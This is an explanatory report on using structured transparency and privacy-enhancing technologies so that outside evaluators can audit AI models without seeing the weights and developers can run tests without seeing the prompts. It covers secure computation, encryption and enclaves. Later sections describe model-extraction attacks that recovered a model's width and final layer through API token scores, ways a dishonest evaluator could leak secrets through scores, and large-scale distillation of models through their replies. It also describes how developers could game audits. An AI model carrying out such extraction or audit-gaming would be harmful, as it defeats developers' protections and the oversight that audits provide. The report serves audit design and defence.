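# Structured transparency: overseeing AI systems without disclosing their secrets

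## What structured transparency is, and the problems it addresses

Structured transparency is a framework for deciding who may learn what from sensitive information, and for enforcing that decision, often with cryptography or special hardware. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford, and at OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, published it in 2020. Their examples were scientific data, smart energy meters and credit scores. Some of them have since proposed using it to let outsiders examine AI models that the owners will not hand over.

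### A claim that neither side can check alone

Suppose a company, the developer, says that its language model gives harmful replies to fewer than 2% of the prompts in a safety test. The test belongs to an outside organisation, the evaluator, which has never published its 1,000 prompts. The developer is claiming that at most 19 replies are harmful. Anyone who had both the prompts and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) could easily check this by running every prompt, applying an agreed rule for what counts as harmful, and counting the harmful replies.

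The developer holds the model's weights and the evaluator holds the test prompts. With a copy of the weights, a rival could use the model without paying, and a malicious user could train away its safeguards. With a copy of the 1,000 prompts, the developer could train the model to behave well on them without changing the rest of its behaviour, and the test would then measure very little. This is the mutual privacy problem, in which each side of an audit needs something the other wants to keep secret. Both sides would like a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the weights.

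Developers' reluctance to grant access is a practical obstacle to outside research. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says researchers struggle to get access because companies have legitimate concerns about security, privacy and intellectual property. Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, gave a longer list of concerns in a statement on a US Senate website, which also included legal exposure, public relations and cost.

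The usual answer is a non-disclosure agreement, under which the evaluator could send its prompts to the developer, and the developer could run the test and report the score. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* concedes that such agreements reduce the risk only somewhat, and in an audit the remaining risk is large because a breach leaves little trace. If the next version of the model scores better, the evaluator cannot tell from the score whether the model has become safer or was trained on the prompts. If the developer sends its weights to the evaluator instead, the developer bears the same risk. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) points out that open-source licences have a similar weakness, because the right to sue does not prevent misuse and the developer may never learn of it.

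Publishing the weights would let the evaluator run the test on its own machines and keep the prompts to itself. But as Bluemke and colleagues observe, the developer would lose its competitive edge and any technical means of stopping dangerous uses. It would also be deciding for everyone else that a system with both useful and harmful applications should be available to anyone.

Alternatively, a trusted inspector could hold both assets. Neither side would learn the other's secret, but the inspector would learn both. The developer and evaluator would have to rely on the honesty of the inspector's staff and the security of its computers. The public, having seen neither the weights nor the prompts, would have to take the inspector's word for the number.

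In a more modest arrangement, the weights stay where they are and the evaluator sends its prompts through an API, the interface by which other programs query a model. Bluemke and colleagues think this solves much of the problem, since the developer keeps the only copy of the model, can set rules for its use and can withdraw access. This does protect the model, but it doesn't keep the test secret, because the prompts ordinarily arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. The evaluator also can't tell whether the model that replied is the one the public will get.

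An evaluator that can only send prompts and read replies has black-box access. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, and white-box access means seeing and using the whole model, including its weights. Black-box access is enough to check the 2% claim, but finding out why the model gave its harmful replies may take more. Access also varies in what it covers. Irene Solaiman's scheme, which Bluemke and colleagues borrow, distinguishes between the model itself, materials for assessing its risks (such as the owner's earlier test results), and what someone would need to rebuild it (such as the training code). An evaluator could therefore have the weights without knowing anything about how the developer produced them.

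### Which flow, and how to enforce it

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, define structured transparency as the extent to which a system meets standards, set in advance, for who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. It is therefore a matter of degree, and a system has it only relative to a chosen flow of information. Their example is an election, whose designers want every vote to count and the public to know the total, without anyone learning how anybody else voted. The secret ballot is the means of achieving that flow. A bomb-sniffing dog is another old example, since it shows that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about the contents.

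The parties to the audit have to decide which information flow they want. The evaluator might learn the exact number of harmful replies, or only whether it is below 20, and might or might not see the replies that failed. The parties also have to decide whether the developer hears the result before the public does, and whether the evaluator may run the test again next month. They could even agree to release the result only if it is favourable, and the technology would enforce that flow as reliably as any other.

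Trask and colleagues deliberately do not say what ends structured transparency should serve. They acknowledge that a company could train an algorithm on perfectly encrypted records of its users' behaviour, publish nothing that identifies anyone, and still use what it learned to manipulate those users. They call the tools "morally agnostic", and one has to ask for whom a given information flow is ideal. People who are told that an audit has structured transparency therefore learn little about it until they know which flow its designers chose and who those designers were.

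Proponents explain the goals of structured transparency using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. In her view, people want information to flow appropriately, and restricting access is only sometimes the way to achieve that. Each social setting has its own norms about which flows are appropriate. In an example from the second part of OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity*, a patient may gladly tell a doctor what she would never tell an insurer or an employer, so neither silence nor full disclosure would suit her. The theory fits AI audits imperfectly. Medicine and education have had a long time to develop norms about personal information, but there is no comparable custom about who may inspect a company's model weights, and much of AI governance consists of arguing about what that custom should be.

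Trask and colleagues credit the name "structured transparency" to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology. Four of the paper's five authors gave OpenMined as an affiliation, and OpenMined soon built a platform, described in *Syft 0.5* (2021), whose stated theoretical basis is contextual integrity and structured transparency. The people who promote the framework are therefore largely the people who make tools for it. This is some reason to be careful with claims about how ready the tools are, but no reason to doubt the definitions.

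In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues extended the idea to AI governance, arguing that scrutinising a model raises the same difficulties as scrutinising private data. Besides outside testing, they wanted users to be able to check that a deployed model is the one that passed its audit, companies to be able to monitor a therapy app without reading the conversations, and several parties to be able to control a jointly built model. They expected these uses to need much of the same software, so they urged developers to agree on open standards before each built a separate system. Drexler has extended the idea to policing and arms control. The building blocks in his *Security without Dystopia* (2024) are mostly institutional devices with a technical core: limits on how many questions an agency may put to a database, time windows outside which records stay sealed, and permissions that require keys from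 several parties.

### Copying, bundling, editing and the overseer

Theorists have changed their list of obstacles over the years. In December 2020, Trask and colleagues named three: copying, bundling and recursive oversight. Bluemke and colleagues added the edit problem in 2023. In March 2024, Trask, Garfinkel, Dafoe, Drexler and others released a revised version of the 2020 paper, retitled *Structured Transparency*. It presents the copy problem as the central one, made worse by the other three, and renames "recursive oversight" as "recursive enforcement".

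The copy problem is that anyone who receives a copy of information also gains control over its use. Law may punish misuse later, but nothing technical prevents it. Published model weights are the clearest example in AI, because the developer can neither recall them nor see who is running them. The problem grows quickly with the number of participants. As *Structured Transparency* points out, if everyone in a group of *n* parties shares something with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1) separate acts of sharing. A developer and an evaluator have two, and adding an inspector and a government regulator brings the total to twelve.

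Once information is out, no technique restores control over it. But a party that never sees the information has nothing to copy, and a double-blind evaluation depends entirely on this. The distinction reconciles claims about the copy problem that seem contradictory. Trask and colleagues write in their abstract that the barriers are less fundamental than they often appear, but later say that the copy problem can never truly be solved and perhaps should not be. The 2024 revision calls it unsolvable. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* explains that computers operate by making copies, so software that reliably prevented copying would have to be extremely invasive, and that the freedom to copy protects ordinary users too. Elsewhere, however, OpenMined says in its teaching material that particular techniques solve the copy problem.

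Bundling means that it is hard to share one piece of information without sharing others. Sometimes this is because of the format, but more often it is because nobody would believe the piece on its own. A driver's licence shows a barman a name and address when he needs only proof of age, but a scrap of card with just the birth date on it would not persuade him. OpenMined gives the example of software that some courts use to predict whether a prisoner will break parole. The companies behind it could disclose how it works to show that it treats people fairly, but they would lose intellectual property and might teach defendants how to fool it. In the worked example, the developer could make its 2% figure credible by publishing all 1,000 replies, but a reader could then reconstruct many of the prompts.

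OpenMined also describes artificial bundling, where someone powerful could separate the pieces but prefers not to, as when a website requires an email address to read an article. This seems to deserve more attention in audits than it gets. When a developer says it cannot reveal a test result without exposing trade secrets, outsiders often can't tell whether the obstacle is a technical limit or the developer's preference.

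The edit problem arises when the party that stores information changes it before passing it on, and the recipient has no way of knowing. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a model that passes an audit and is then altered before it reaches users. The change need not be dishonest, since developers update their models often, and an audit score from before an update may no longer apply to the product.

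Appointing an overseer, which is many people's first response to these problems, creates the recursive oversight problem. The overseer has to see the information to protect it, so one more party, and a better-informed one, could misuse it. OpenMined gives the example of a student who works with medical records. The supervisor cannot detect misuse on the student's computer, so the records move to the supervisor's machine, where the supervisor can misuse them. The university could watch the supervisor, but then somebody would have to watch the university. An AI inspectorate would be in the supervisor's position on a much larger scale. If it kept the weights of every leading model and every evaluator's secret tests, it would know more than any of the companies it inspected and would be an obvious target for theft.

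### What kind of flow an audit is

Trask and colleagues sort information flows by difficulty. In a messaging flow, an intermediary carries information from one party to another, and a sealed envelope or encryption is usually enough to keep the intermediary from reading it. In a service-provider flow, an outside party computes an answer for the data's owner, as when a hospital sends a scan to a company's model and receives a reading. Until recently, the provider nearly always had to see the scan. An aggregation flow shares this problem and is harder because the party doing the computing wants to learn a fact for itself.

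An audit is an aggregation flow because the answer goes to the evaluator, who wants to know something about an asset that belongs to somebody else. The category doesn't require thousands of contributors, as in a census or survey, and the worked example has only two. Encrypting the channel between the parties would not solve the main problem, because the developer has to worry about what the evaluator, a legitimate recipient, can work out.

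An audit may look for a general tendency, such as the 2% figure, or for a single item in a large mass of data, such as the one prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon. The second kind of audit will be harder to arrange, because a safeguard that blurs individual entries leaves a rate mostly intact but may hide the entry the evaluator is looking for.

### The five guarantees

Trask and colleagues break a flow into five guarantees to make it enforceable, and they explain each with a letter. Input privacy lets people process information without seeing it, as an envelope lets the postal service carry a letter unread. Output privacy prevents whoever receives a result from inferring more about the inputs than the parties agreed, as when the writer leaves private matters out of the letter. Input verification provides assurance that the inputs are what they are said to be, as a signature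 does for a letter. Output verification provides assurance that the agreed computation ran correctly on those inputs, as a wax seal shows that nobody tampered with the letter on the way. Flow governance is control over who can authorise, change or stop the computation and release its result, as when the letter travels in a safe and only the recipient knows the combination.

The comparison is helpful for the two kinds of privacy but less helpful for the rest of the framework. A letter involves no computation, and Trask and colleagues note that without computation the distinction between verifying inputs and verifying outputs can disappear. The safe is also a poor model of an audit because it gives the recipient sole control, which a developer would not accept. A safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys, which they mention elsewhere, is a better model.

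The guarantees are separate, so a system can provide all but one of them and still produce a misleading result. For example, the developer and the evaluator might build a system in which neither can see the other's asset and the only output is the percentage. The system proves that the program ran as agreed, and neither party can start, alter or halt it alone. It produces a result of 1.4%, but the developer has loaded a specially cautious version of its model, which it has no intention of selling. Input privacy, output privacy, output verification and flow governance all hold, and the result is accurate for the model tested. It is misleading because no customer will ever use that model, and nothing in the system verified the input.

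Without output verification, the developer could load the right model and report 1.4% regardless of the actual result. Without output privacy, a correct report might quote so many replies that the developer could work out the prompts. If the developer alone can stop the run, it can do so at the twentieth harmful reply and prevent a failing score. And if an engineer can read the prompts in the machine's memory during the test, input privacy has failed, even if the result is correct.

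Some flows don't need all five guarantees. In their discussion of smart meters, Trask and colleagues judge that nobody has an incentive to falsify the readings, so the two verification guarantees are probably unnecessary. In an audit of a commercial model, the party being audited does have an incentive to falsify, because a good score is worth money to it. Audits also reveal a tension between the privacy and verification guarantees, because the traditional way to verify something is to look at it, as a tax inspector does with accounts. Most of the framework's promise for AI depends on whether new techniques make it possible to verify something without looking at it.

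The guarantees correspond loosely to the obstacles. A post in OpenMined's course series, *Structured Transparency: Ensuring Input and Output Privacy*, pairs input privacy with the copy problem and output privacy with bundling. Input verification naturally addresses the edit problem. Bluemke and colleagues suggest addressing the endless series of overseers with output verification, which lets an auditor confirm a result without seeing the data, while OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* suggests flow governance that gives several parties a veto. The meaning of "output verification" also varies. The OpenMined post uses it to cover whether an algorithm is fair or accurate. The narrower sense is safer for audits and covers only whether the agreed test ran properly, not whether it was a good test.

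A privacy-enhancing technology (PET) is a technical method that supports one or more of the guarantees. The main candidates for input privacy are secure multi-party computation (MPC) and secure enclaves. MPC is a protocol by which several parties compute a result from inputs they keep secret from one another. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents stay encrypted, even from the machine's operator. It can also produce a remote attestation, a report signed by the hardware and identifying the software the enclave is running. Differential privacy, which supports output privacy, is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of published results. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs support verification. A commitment is a short value, published in advance, that binds a party to a file without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that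 a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else.

Trask and colleagues expected no single privacy-enhancing technology to suffice and called for a patchwork of technical, institutional and social measures. They also wrote in 2020 that the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use, and Bluemke and colleagues repeated that sentence word for word in 2023. In 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* described a new level of maturity, based on infrastructure that OpenMined itself had built.

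## Input privacy: computing on a model and a test that stay hidden

Under Trask and colleagues' formal definition of input privacy, several parties supply inputs to one or more computing parties, who cannot know the inputs, the intermediate values or the outputs, except any output meant for them. The intermediate values matter because a language model turns a prompt, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers that still carry information about the prompt.

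Input privacy is defined by what people are able to learn, which distinguishes it from more familiar protections. Access control can limit which of the developer's employees may open the file of test prompts, but the machine that runs the test still has to open it, and whoever administers that machine can open it too. A confidentiality agreement only penalises misuse by people who can read the prompts. Output privacy concerns the result, so both kinds of privacy matter when an evaluator's own computer does half the computation and the evaluator then receives the score.

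### What each side hides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, state the mutual privacy problem in terms of sets. Let Iₘ be everything the model's owner knows and Iₑ everything the evaluator knows. Each has a private set, Pₘ or Pₑ, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set of things it may demand from the other, so Rₑ is part of what the owner knows and Rₘ is part of what the evaluator knows. There is a privacy problem if one side requires something the other wants to keep private, and a mutual one if this happens in both directions:

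Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

"Information" here includes the use of a model and assurances about the other side's conduct, as well as facts.

In the worked example, the developer's private set contains the weights, and the evaluator requires at least the use of them. The evaluator's private set contains the 1,000 prompts. It is less obvious that the developer requires these, since it doesn't need to read them. Bucknall and colleagues concede this, but expect that a developer who wants to ensure the evaluator stays within agreed bounds will watch the test and so see the prompts. A simpler reason the developer requires them is that an ordinary computer cannot run a model on a prompt it doesn't hold in readable form.

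Input privacy removes this simpler reason, because neither side has to read a file merely to compute on it. This shrinks the required sets and leaves both private sets unchanged. Input privacy helps less with items that one side wants to inspect for their own sake. The inventory below, drawn from Bucknall and colleagues, includes several such items, though few audits would involve all of them.

| Secret | Why its owner hides it | Why the other side may want it |
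|---|---|---|
| Developer's weights and internal values | They cost a great deal to produce, a thief could misuse them, and internal values can help someone rebuild the model | Stronger tests and quicker searches for prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Developer's architecture, training and sampling methods | Rivals could copy the gains in efficiency | Clues to why the model behaves as it does |
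| Developer's training data | It is costly to assemble and may contain personal or copyrighted material | To see whether the model solved a problem or had met it in training |
| Developer's model versions and safeguards | Details could help users get round the safeguards, and a developer may prefer to have a different version tested | To confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, and to test a version without safeguards |
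| Evaluator's test prompts | The developer could train on them, and some contain dangerous information | To check that the evaluator stays within bounds |
| Evaluator's methods and metrics | The developer could tune the model to the measure | To help the evaluator test the model better |

Bucknall and colleagues think the evaluator's secrets get too little attention, and they compare the risk of exposing them to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and changed the emission controls in response. An AI developer wouldn't need such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark guarded against this kind of risk when they tested OpenAI's o3 model by using a "semi-private" set of questions and withholding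 the fully private one. Some developers promise certain customers that they will not retain prompts, but an evaluator has no evident way to check. It also can't easily insist on better terms, because these audits are voluntary and the developer can refuse to take part.

Hiding the evaluator's methods also has a drawback. After the organisation now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour had they known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving the evaluator more access would bring many of the same benefits, and that independence may be worth some duplicated effort. This seems right for a fixed test like the one for the 2% claim, since the developer's help adds little and its knowledge of the prompts could ruin the test.

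### Splitting numbers into shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) usually starts by splitting each secret number into random-looking pieces. Suppose all arithmetic wraps round at 101, so that 108 counts as 7. The developer wants to hide the number 7, which might be one of its model's weights. It picks 60 at random, keeps it, and sends the evaluator 48, because 60 + 48 = 108. The evaluator wants to hide a 5 from a prompt. It sends the developer 90 and keeps 16, because 90 + 16 = 106. Neither side learns anything about the other's secret from the piece it receives, since the missing piece could be any number from 0 to 100 and each would give a different secret.

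Each side now adds the pieces it holds. The developer gets 60 + 90 = 150, which wraps to 49, and the evaluator gets 48 + 16 = 64. They then add these two results to get 113, which wraps to 12, the sum of 7 and 5. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) calls this arithmetic sharing and explains that addition needs no messages between the parties until they reveal the answer.

Multiplication requires the two sides to exchange messages. Modulo 101, 7 × 5 equals (60 + 48) × (90 + 16), which expands into four products. The developer can compute 60 × 90 alone, and the evaluator can compute 48 × 16. But 60 × 16 and 48 × 90 each need one number from each side, and sending those numbers to each other would reveal the secrets.

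The usual remedy is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance and split into pieces like everything else. Suppose the triple is 20, 30 and 95 (600 wraps to 95). The parties jointly reveal 7 − 20 and 5 − 30, which wrap to 88 and 76. The evaluator doesn't know the 20, so the 88 is no help in finding the 7, and the 30 protects the 5 in the same way. The product is then

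95 + (88 × 30) + (76 × 20) + (88 × 76) = 10,943

which wraps to 35. Each party can compute its piece of this sum alone, because every term contains at most one hidden number. Each triple is good for one multiplication only, since using the same random number to mask two secrets would reveal the difference between them.

A language model needs billions of multiplications. The parties can exchange the messages for many of them at once, but they must finish each layer before starting the next. Other steps, such as Softmax, which turns scores into proportions, need further exchanges. Running time therefore depends heavily on the network. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) measured 1.15 seconds for one run of BERT-base, a small language model, and estimated 9.94 seconds for the same run over a wide-area network.

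Ma and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on a 64-token input (a token is a word or part of one). The run took 10.6 seconds and required 160 GB of key material that could be used only once. This run time makes the technique look more practical for audits than it is, because the system treats the weights as public by default and assumes that a trusted dealer prepares the key material. Protocols that run directly between two parties can also hide the weights, as *From Models to Services* (2026) explains, but most published tests of cryptographic methods stop at models the size of BERT. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that one such protocol, BumbleBee, takes about eight minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model on ordinary processors. At that speed, one machine would take about a year and a half to produce a 100-token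 reply to each of the 1,000 prompts.

MPC protects secrets only if the holders of the pieces don't pool them. If the developer and evaluator hold the pieces themselves, neither can recover the other's secret without the other's help. If they use two outside servers instead, they have to trust the operators not to collude, and Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee this when one provider runs both servers in the same building. Ma and colleagues' system is also secure only against "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. A company whose product is being tested may have reason to break the protocol.

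### Computing on ciphertexts

With homomorphic encryption, a single computer can do the whole computation on encrypted data. The evaluator encrypts a prompt with a key that only it holds and sends the ciphertext, the scrambled version, to the developer. Adding or multiplying two ciphertexts gives a ciphertext of the sum or product of the original numbers. The developer's server can therefore apply the model's weights to the encrypted prompt and return an encrypted result for the evaluator to decrypt. The weights stay readable on the server, which is acceptable in an audit because the server belongs to the developer.

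Each operation adds a little noise to the ciphertext, so the server must periodically run a slow clean-up step, called bootstrapping, before the noise corrupts the answer. The server can also only add and multiply, so engineers have to replace functions such as Softmax with polynomials that closely match them over the expected range of values. A value outside that range can produce a wrong answer.

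An audit would therefore test a close approximation of the model. MPC has a similar problem because it rounds numbers. Ma and colleagues found differences of up to 0.59 percentage points between ordinary and protected runs of small models. On a 1,000-prompt test, a difference that large would be about six replies, which could turn a pass with 17 harmful replies into a fail.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, report that one pass of Llama-3-8B over a 128-token input took 366.4 seconds on a single NVIDIA H100, an AI processor. That was 4.5 times as fast as an earlier method on the same hardware, but at this rate generating one token of reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would still take more than four days. More processors would help, and *TurboFHE* (2026) describes software that plans how to divide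 the work among them. Huang and colleagues expect hardware trends to favour homomorphic encryption over MPC, because processors generally improve faster than networks.

The evaluator has to trust the mathematics behind the encryption and protect its own key. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol, and they do not try to hide the model from the client. In their design, the client converts each token into its initial list of numbers and then encrypts that list, so an evaluator would need a copy of the conversion table, which is part of the model.

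Computation is faster when the data's owner runs more of the model. *Syft 0.5* describes an experiment with images of handwritten digits in which the images' owner ran the early layers unencrypted and the model's owner ran only the later steps under encryption. This cut computation time from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds, but each extra layer handed over made the model easier to steal.

### Encrypting the memory

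A secure enclave avoids most of this slowdown because the processor computes on readable data at close to its normal speed. The enclave protects the data by keeping it unreadable everywhere else. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and withholds the keys from both the machine's operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. The system also encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic.

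The enclave is meant to shut out the machine's operator, the operator's other customers and anyone with physical access to the machine. In the worked example, the developer and the evaluator would each send an encrypted file into the enclave, and a program inside would run the test and release only the count. The enclave could even sit in the developer's own data centre without letting the developer's staff read the prompts.

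However, the program inside the enclave can read everything, so both sides have to approve it beforehand and use remote attestation to check that it is the one running. These checks can expose other secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that one early demonstration hid the weights from the evaluator but revealed the architecture. Both sides also have to trust the companies that designed the chips, but they no longer have to trust the machine's operator, which is an improvement when the operator is the company under audit.

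Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured system on NVIDIA's B200 chips lost about 1–3% of its speed when running language models, while standard software lost 30–40%. Most of the avoidable loss came from sending the GPU thousands of small instructions, each taking about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In a synthetic test, bundling the instructions cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and measured speed without testing whether the protection works.

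Other measurements on the older H100 vary. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4–8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that replies took roughly 21–30% longer. The difference hardly matters for an audit, because even a 40% delay would turn an hour's test into 84 minutes, whereas the cryptographic methods would turn it into months or years. For large models, enclaves are currently the only one of these techniques an evaluator could realistically use, but they require trusting the hardware.

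### What remains exposed

A result can reveal the inputs even when input privacy is perfect. In the addition above, neither side saw the other's number during the computation, but the developer could subtract its own 7 from the answer, 12, and find the evaluator's 5. A count of harmful replies reveals far less, but producing it requires deciding which replies are harmful. An evaluator who reads all 1,000 replies to judge them learns much more about the model than the count. A program can judge them instead, but it has to run under the same protection, which takes more computation.

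The definition also covers only the values of the inputs, but their size can reveal information about them. Fan and colleagues treat prompt length and running time as public. A developer that saw many long prompts might guess that the evaluator was trying to wear down the model's safeguards with long conversations.

Hiding the inputs also makes it harder for each side to know what the other has supplied. The developer could load the wrong model, and the evaluator could secretly submit prompts meant to extract dangerous instructions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private computation may make abuse harder to monitor. They suggest controlling who can use the system, limiting the number of queries and checking outputs when the system reveals them. Those measures would limit what a dishonest evaluator could extract, but they wouldn't show the developer that the 1,000 hidden prompts were the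 ones it had agreed to.

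## Output privacy: what audit results reveal about a model

Output privacy limits what the evaluator can infer from an audit's result to what the parties agreed to disclose. Input privacy can't do this because it protects the inputs only during the computation. A secure enclave or a multi-party protocol will run any program both sides approve, even one that outputs the developer's weights to the evaluator. Some disclosure is unavoidable because every useful result reveals something about the model. For example, an evaluator who learns that 17 of its 1,000 prompts drew harmful replies has learned a fact about the weights.

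### How much a result can carry

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. A pass-or-fail result therefore carries at most 1 bit. The exact count of harmful replies out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4's vocabulary as roughly 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most about 16.6 bits. If the evaluator receives all 1,000 replies and each is 500 tokens long, they carry at most about 8.3 million bits in total.

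These are upper limits. Real text is fairly predictable, so the replies would carry much less information, and a pass that everyone expected carries less than one bit. The limits hold regardless of the evaluator's skill or computing power, as long as nothing but the result gets out.

| | Item | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass or fail | 1 |
| Result | Exact count of harmful replies | 10 |
| Result | 1,000 replies of 500 tokens | up to 8.3 million |
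| Secret | 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 32 billion |
| Secret | A system prompt of 300 tokens | up to 5,000 |
| Secret | The model's width, if there are 16 likely sizes | 4 |
| Secret | Whether a safeguard blocks a given topic | 1 |

The weights are safe by this measure. All 1,000 replies together could reveal at most about 1/4,000 of the information in them, and an evaluator who received only counts would need more than three billion audits to recover the weights.

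The other secrets are much smaller. The replies have room for many copies of a system prompt, the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and a single reply that repeated it would reveal it. The model's width would fit into one count. A dishonest evaluator who wrote the scoring program could have it read the width from the model file and return a number that looked like an ordinary score. The developer should catch this if it inspects the program first. It is harder to catch an evaluator who uses only the hidden prompts, for example by filling one test with prompts on either side of a suspected rule and checking whether the count jumps. Twenty pass-or-fail results can distinguish more than a million possible rules. A low bit count therefore doesn't show that secrets of this size are safe, and the developer has to consider what an evaluator could learn from each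 result if they had chosen the test to uncover a particular secret.

### What token scores gave away

In early 2024, two research teams showed how an innocuous-looking output can expose a model's structure. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. By that stage the model has condensed the text so far into a hidden state, *g*, which is a list of *h* numbers. The number *h* is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, *W*, which has one row for each token:

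*z* = *W* *g*

The list of scores, *z*, may have 100,000 entries, but the model computes them all from only *h* numbers. A tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens might always produce the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Anyone who collected enough of its score lists would notice that the third score is the sum of the first two, whatever the prompt, and conclude that the model's width was two. In large models too, the first *h* lists from different prompts are generally linearly independent, and every later list is a linear combination of them, so the rank of the collection stops rising at *h*.

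The commercial APIs didn't return full score lists, but some returned the scores of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found that its ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, they also recovered both models' final matrices, apart from a linear transformation they could not determine. They measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. They chose not to extract gpt-3.5-turbo's final matrix, which they estimated would cost $2,000 to $8,000.

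The other team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), did publish a figure. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 score lists from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the rank level off between 4,600 and 4,650. They made the sensible guess that the true width was 4,096, lower than the rank they measured, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the rank.

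After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Both teams thought that removing the option to make chosen tokens more or less likely would work, but customers use that option to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues also suggested adding dummy dimensions to the final layer, so that a model looks wider than it is. That might suit a company guarding against competitors, but in an audit it would deliberately give the evaluator false information.

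The damage was limited, because Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer and saw no obvious way to reach the next. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should leave the leak open, because the pattern in the scores works as a signature that lets outsiders tell which model an API is serving and whether the provider has changed it. If the scores change but the pattern stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Closing the leak protects a trade secret but removes one of the few checks that outsiders can make without the developer's help.

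Withholding the scores also makes audits less precise. Bucknall and colleagues point out that using scores reduces the random variation in test results without the need to run each prompt many times. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers would have to ask 100 times to estimate that proportion with a standard error of 5 percentage points. One who sees the score for "yes" can read the proportion from a single run. A program inside an enclave could average the scores over the whole test and release only the average, so that the evaluator wouldn't have to see the individual scores.

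### Copying a model through its replies

The bit ceilings do not rule out distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the replies of another (the teacher). The student does not need the teacher's weights because it has its own and can already produce fluent language, so the replies only have to supply what it lacks.

Most of the recent public evidence comes from companies that say they are victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of sending its Claude models more than 16 million prompts through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported that the largest campaign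 was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

These figures come from only one side. Anthropic matched accounts to companies using request metadata that outsiders cannot inspect, and it cites the campaigns in support of the export controls it favours. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data to support the later allegation that the two companies copied OpenAI's model. The totals measure how much the accused companies took, but not how much they needed or how much their models improved as a result.

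Even if the reported campaign sizes are greatly exaggerated, the evaluator's 1,000 prompts are far fewer. That is less than 1% of the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February list, and Alibaba's operation would have sent that many in about half a minute at its reported peak. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits that used between 1 and 3,000 queries per model or estimate. It would take fifty audits of the largest size to match DeepSeek's 150,000.

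However, a small number of replies can be enough to teach a narrow skill. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and trained an open model on a Google model's written-out reasoning for each. The trained model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The open model was already strong, and the examples may mainly have taught it to use abilities it had. Still, the training set was the same size as the evaluator's test.

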